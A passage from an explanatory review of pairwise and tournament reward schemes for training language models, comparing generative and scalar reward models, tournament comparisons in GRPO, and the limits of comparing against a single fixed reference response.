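The extra comparisons can still be worth making. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a generative reward model ranked responses much better than a scalar one trained on the same data, but lost most of that advantage when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward. They attribute the loss to reasoning pushing that probability towards 0 or 1, the same narrowing that short explanations cause in prompted judges. Rewarding each response for the number of others it beat raised the policy's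 score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

Tournaments need fewer comparisons than judging every pair of answers. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains policies to write long answers, they reduced judge calls per prompt from 28 to 21 and training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours. The policy scored 39.0 with pointwise rewards, 46.3 with all pairs and 52.3 with tournaments. The time saving is a safer finding than the higher score, because it is surprising that fewer comparisons gave a better policy.

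The pairwise method that takes the least compute compares each response with a single reference response, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of responses (*IRPM*, 2026). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training a large model this way, with a fixed reference for each comparison. If the judge only picks a winner, then once the policy beats the reference every time, all of its responses earn the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal from them. The developer then needs a stronger reference or a judge that also scores the size of the win.
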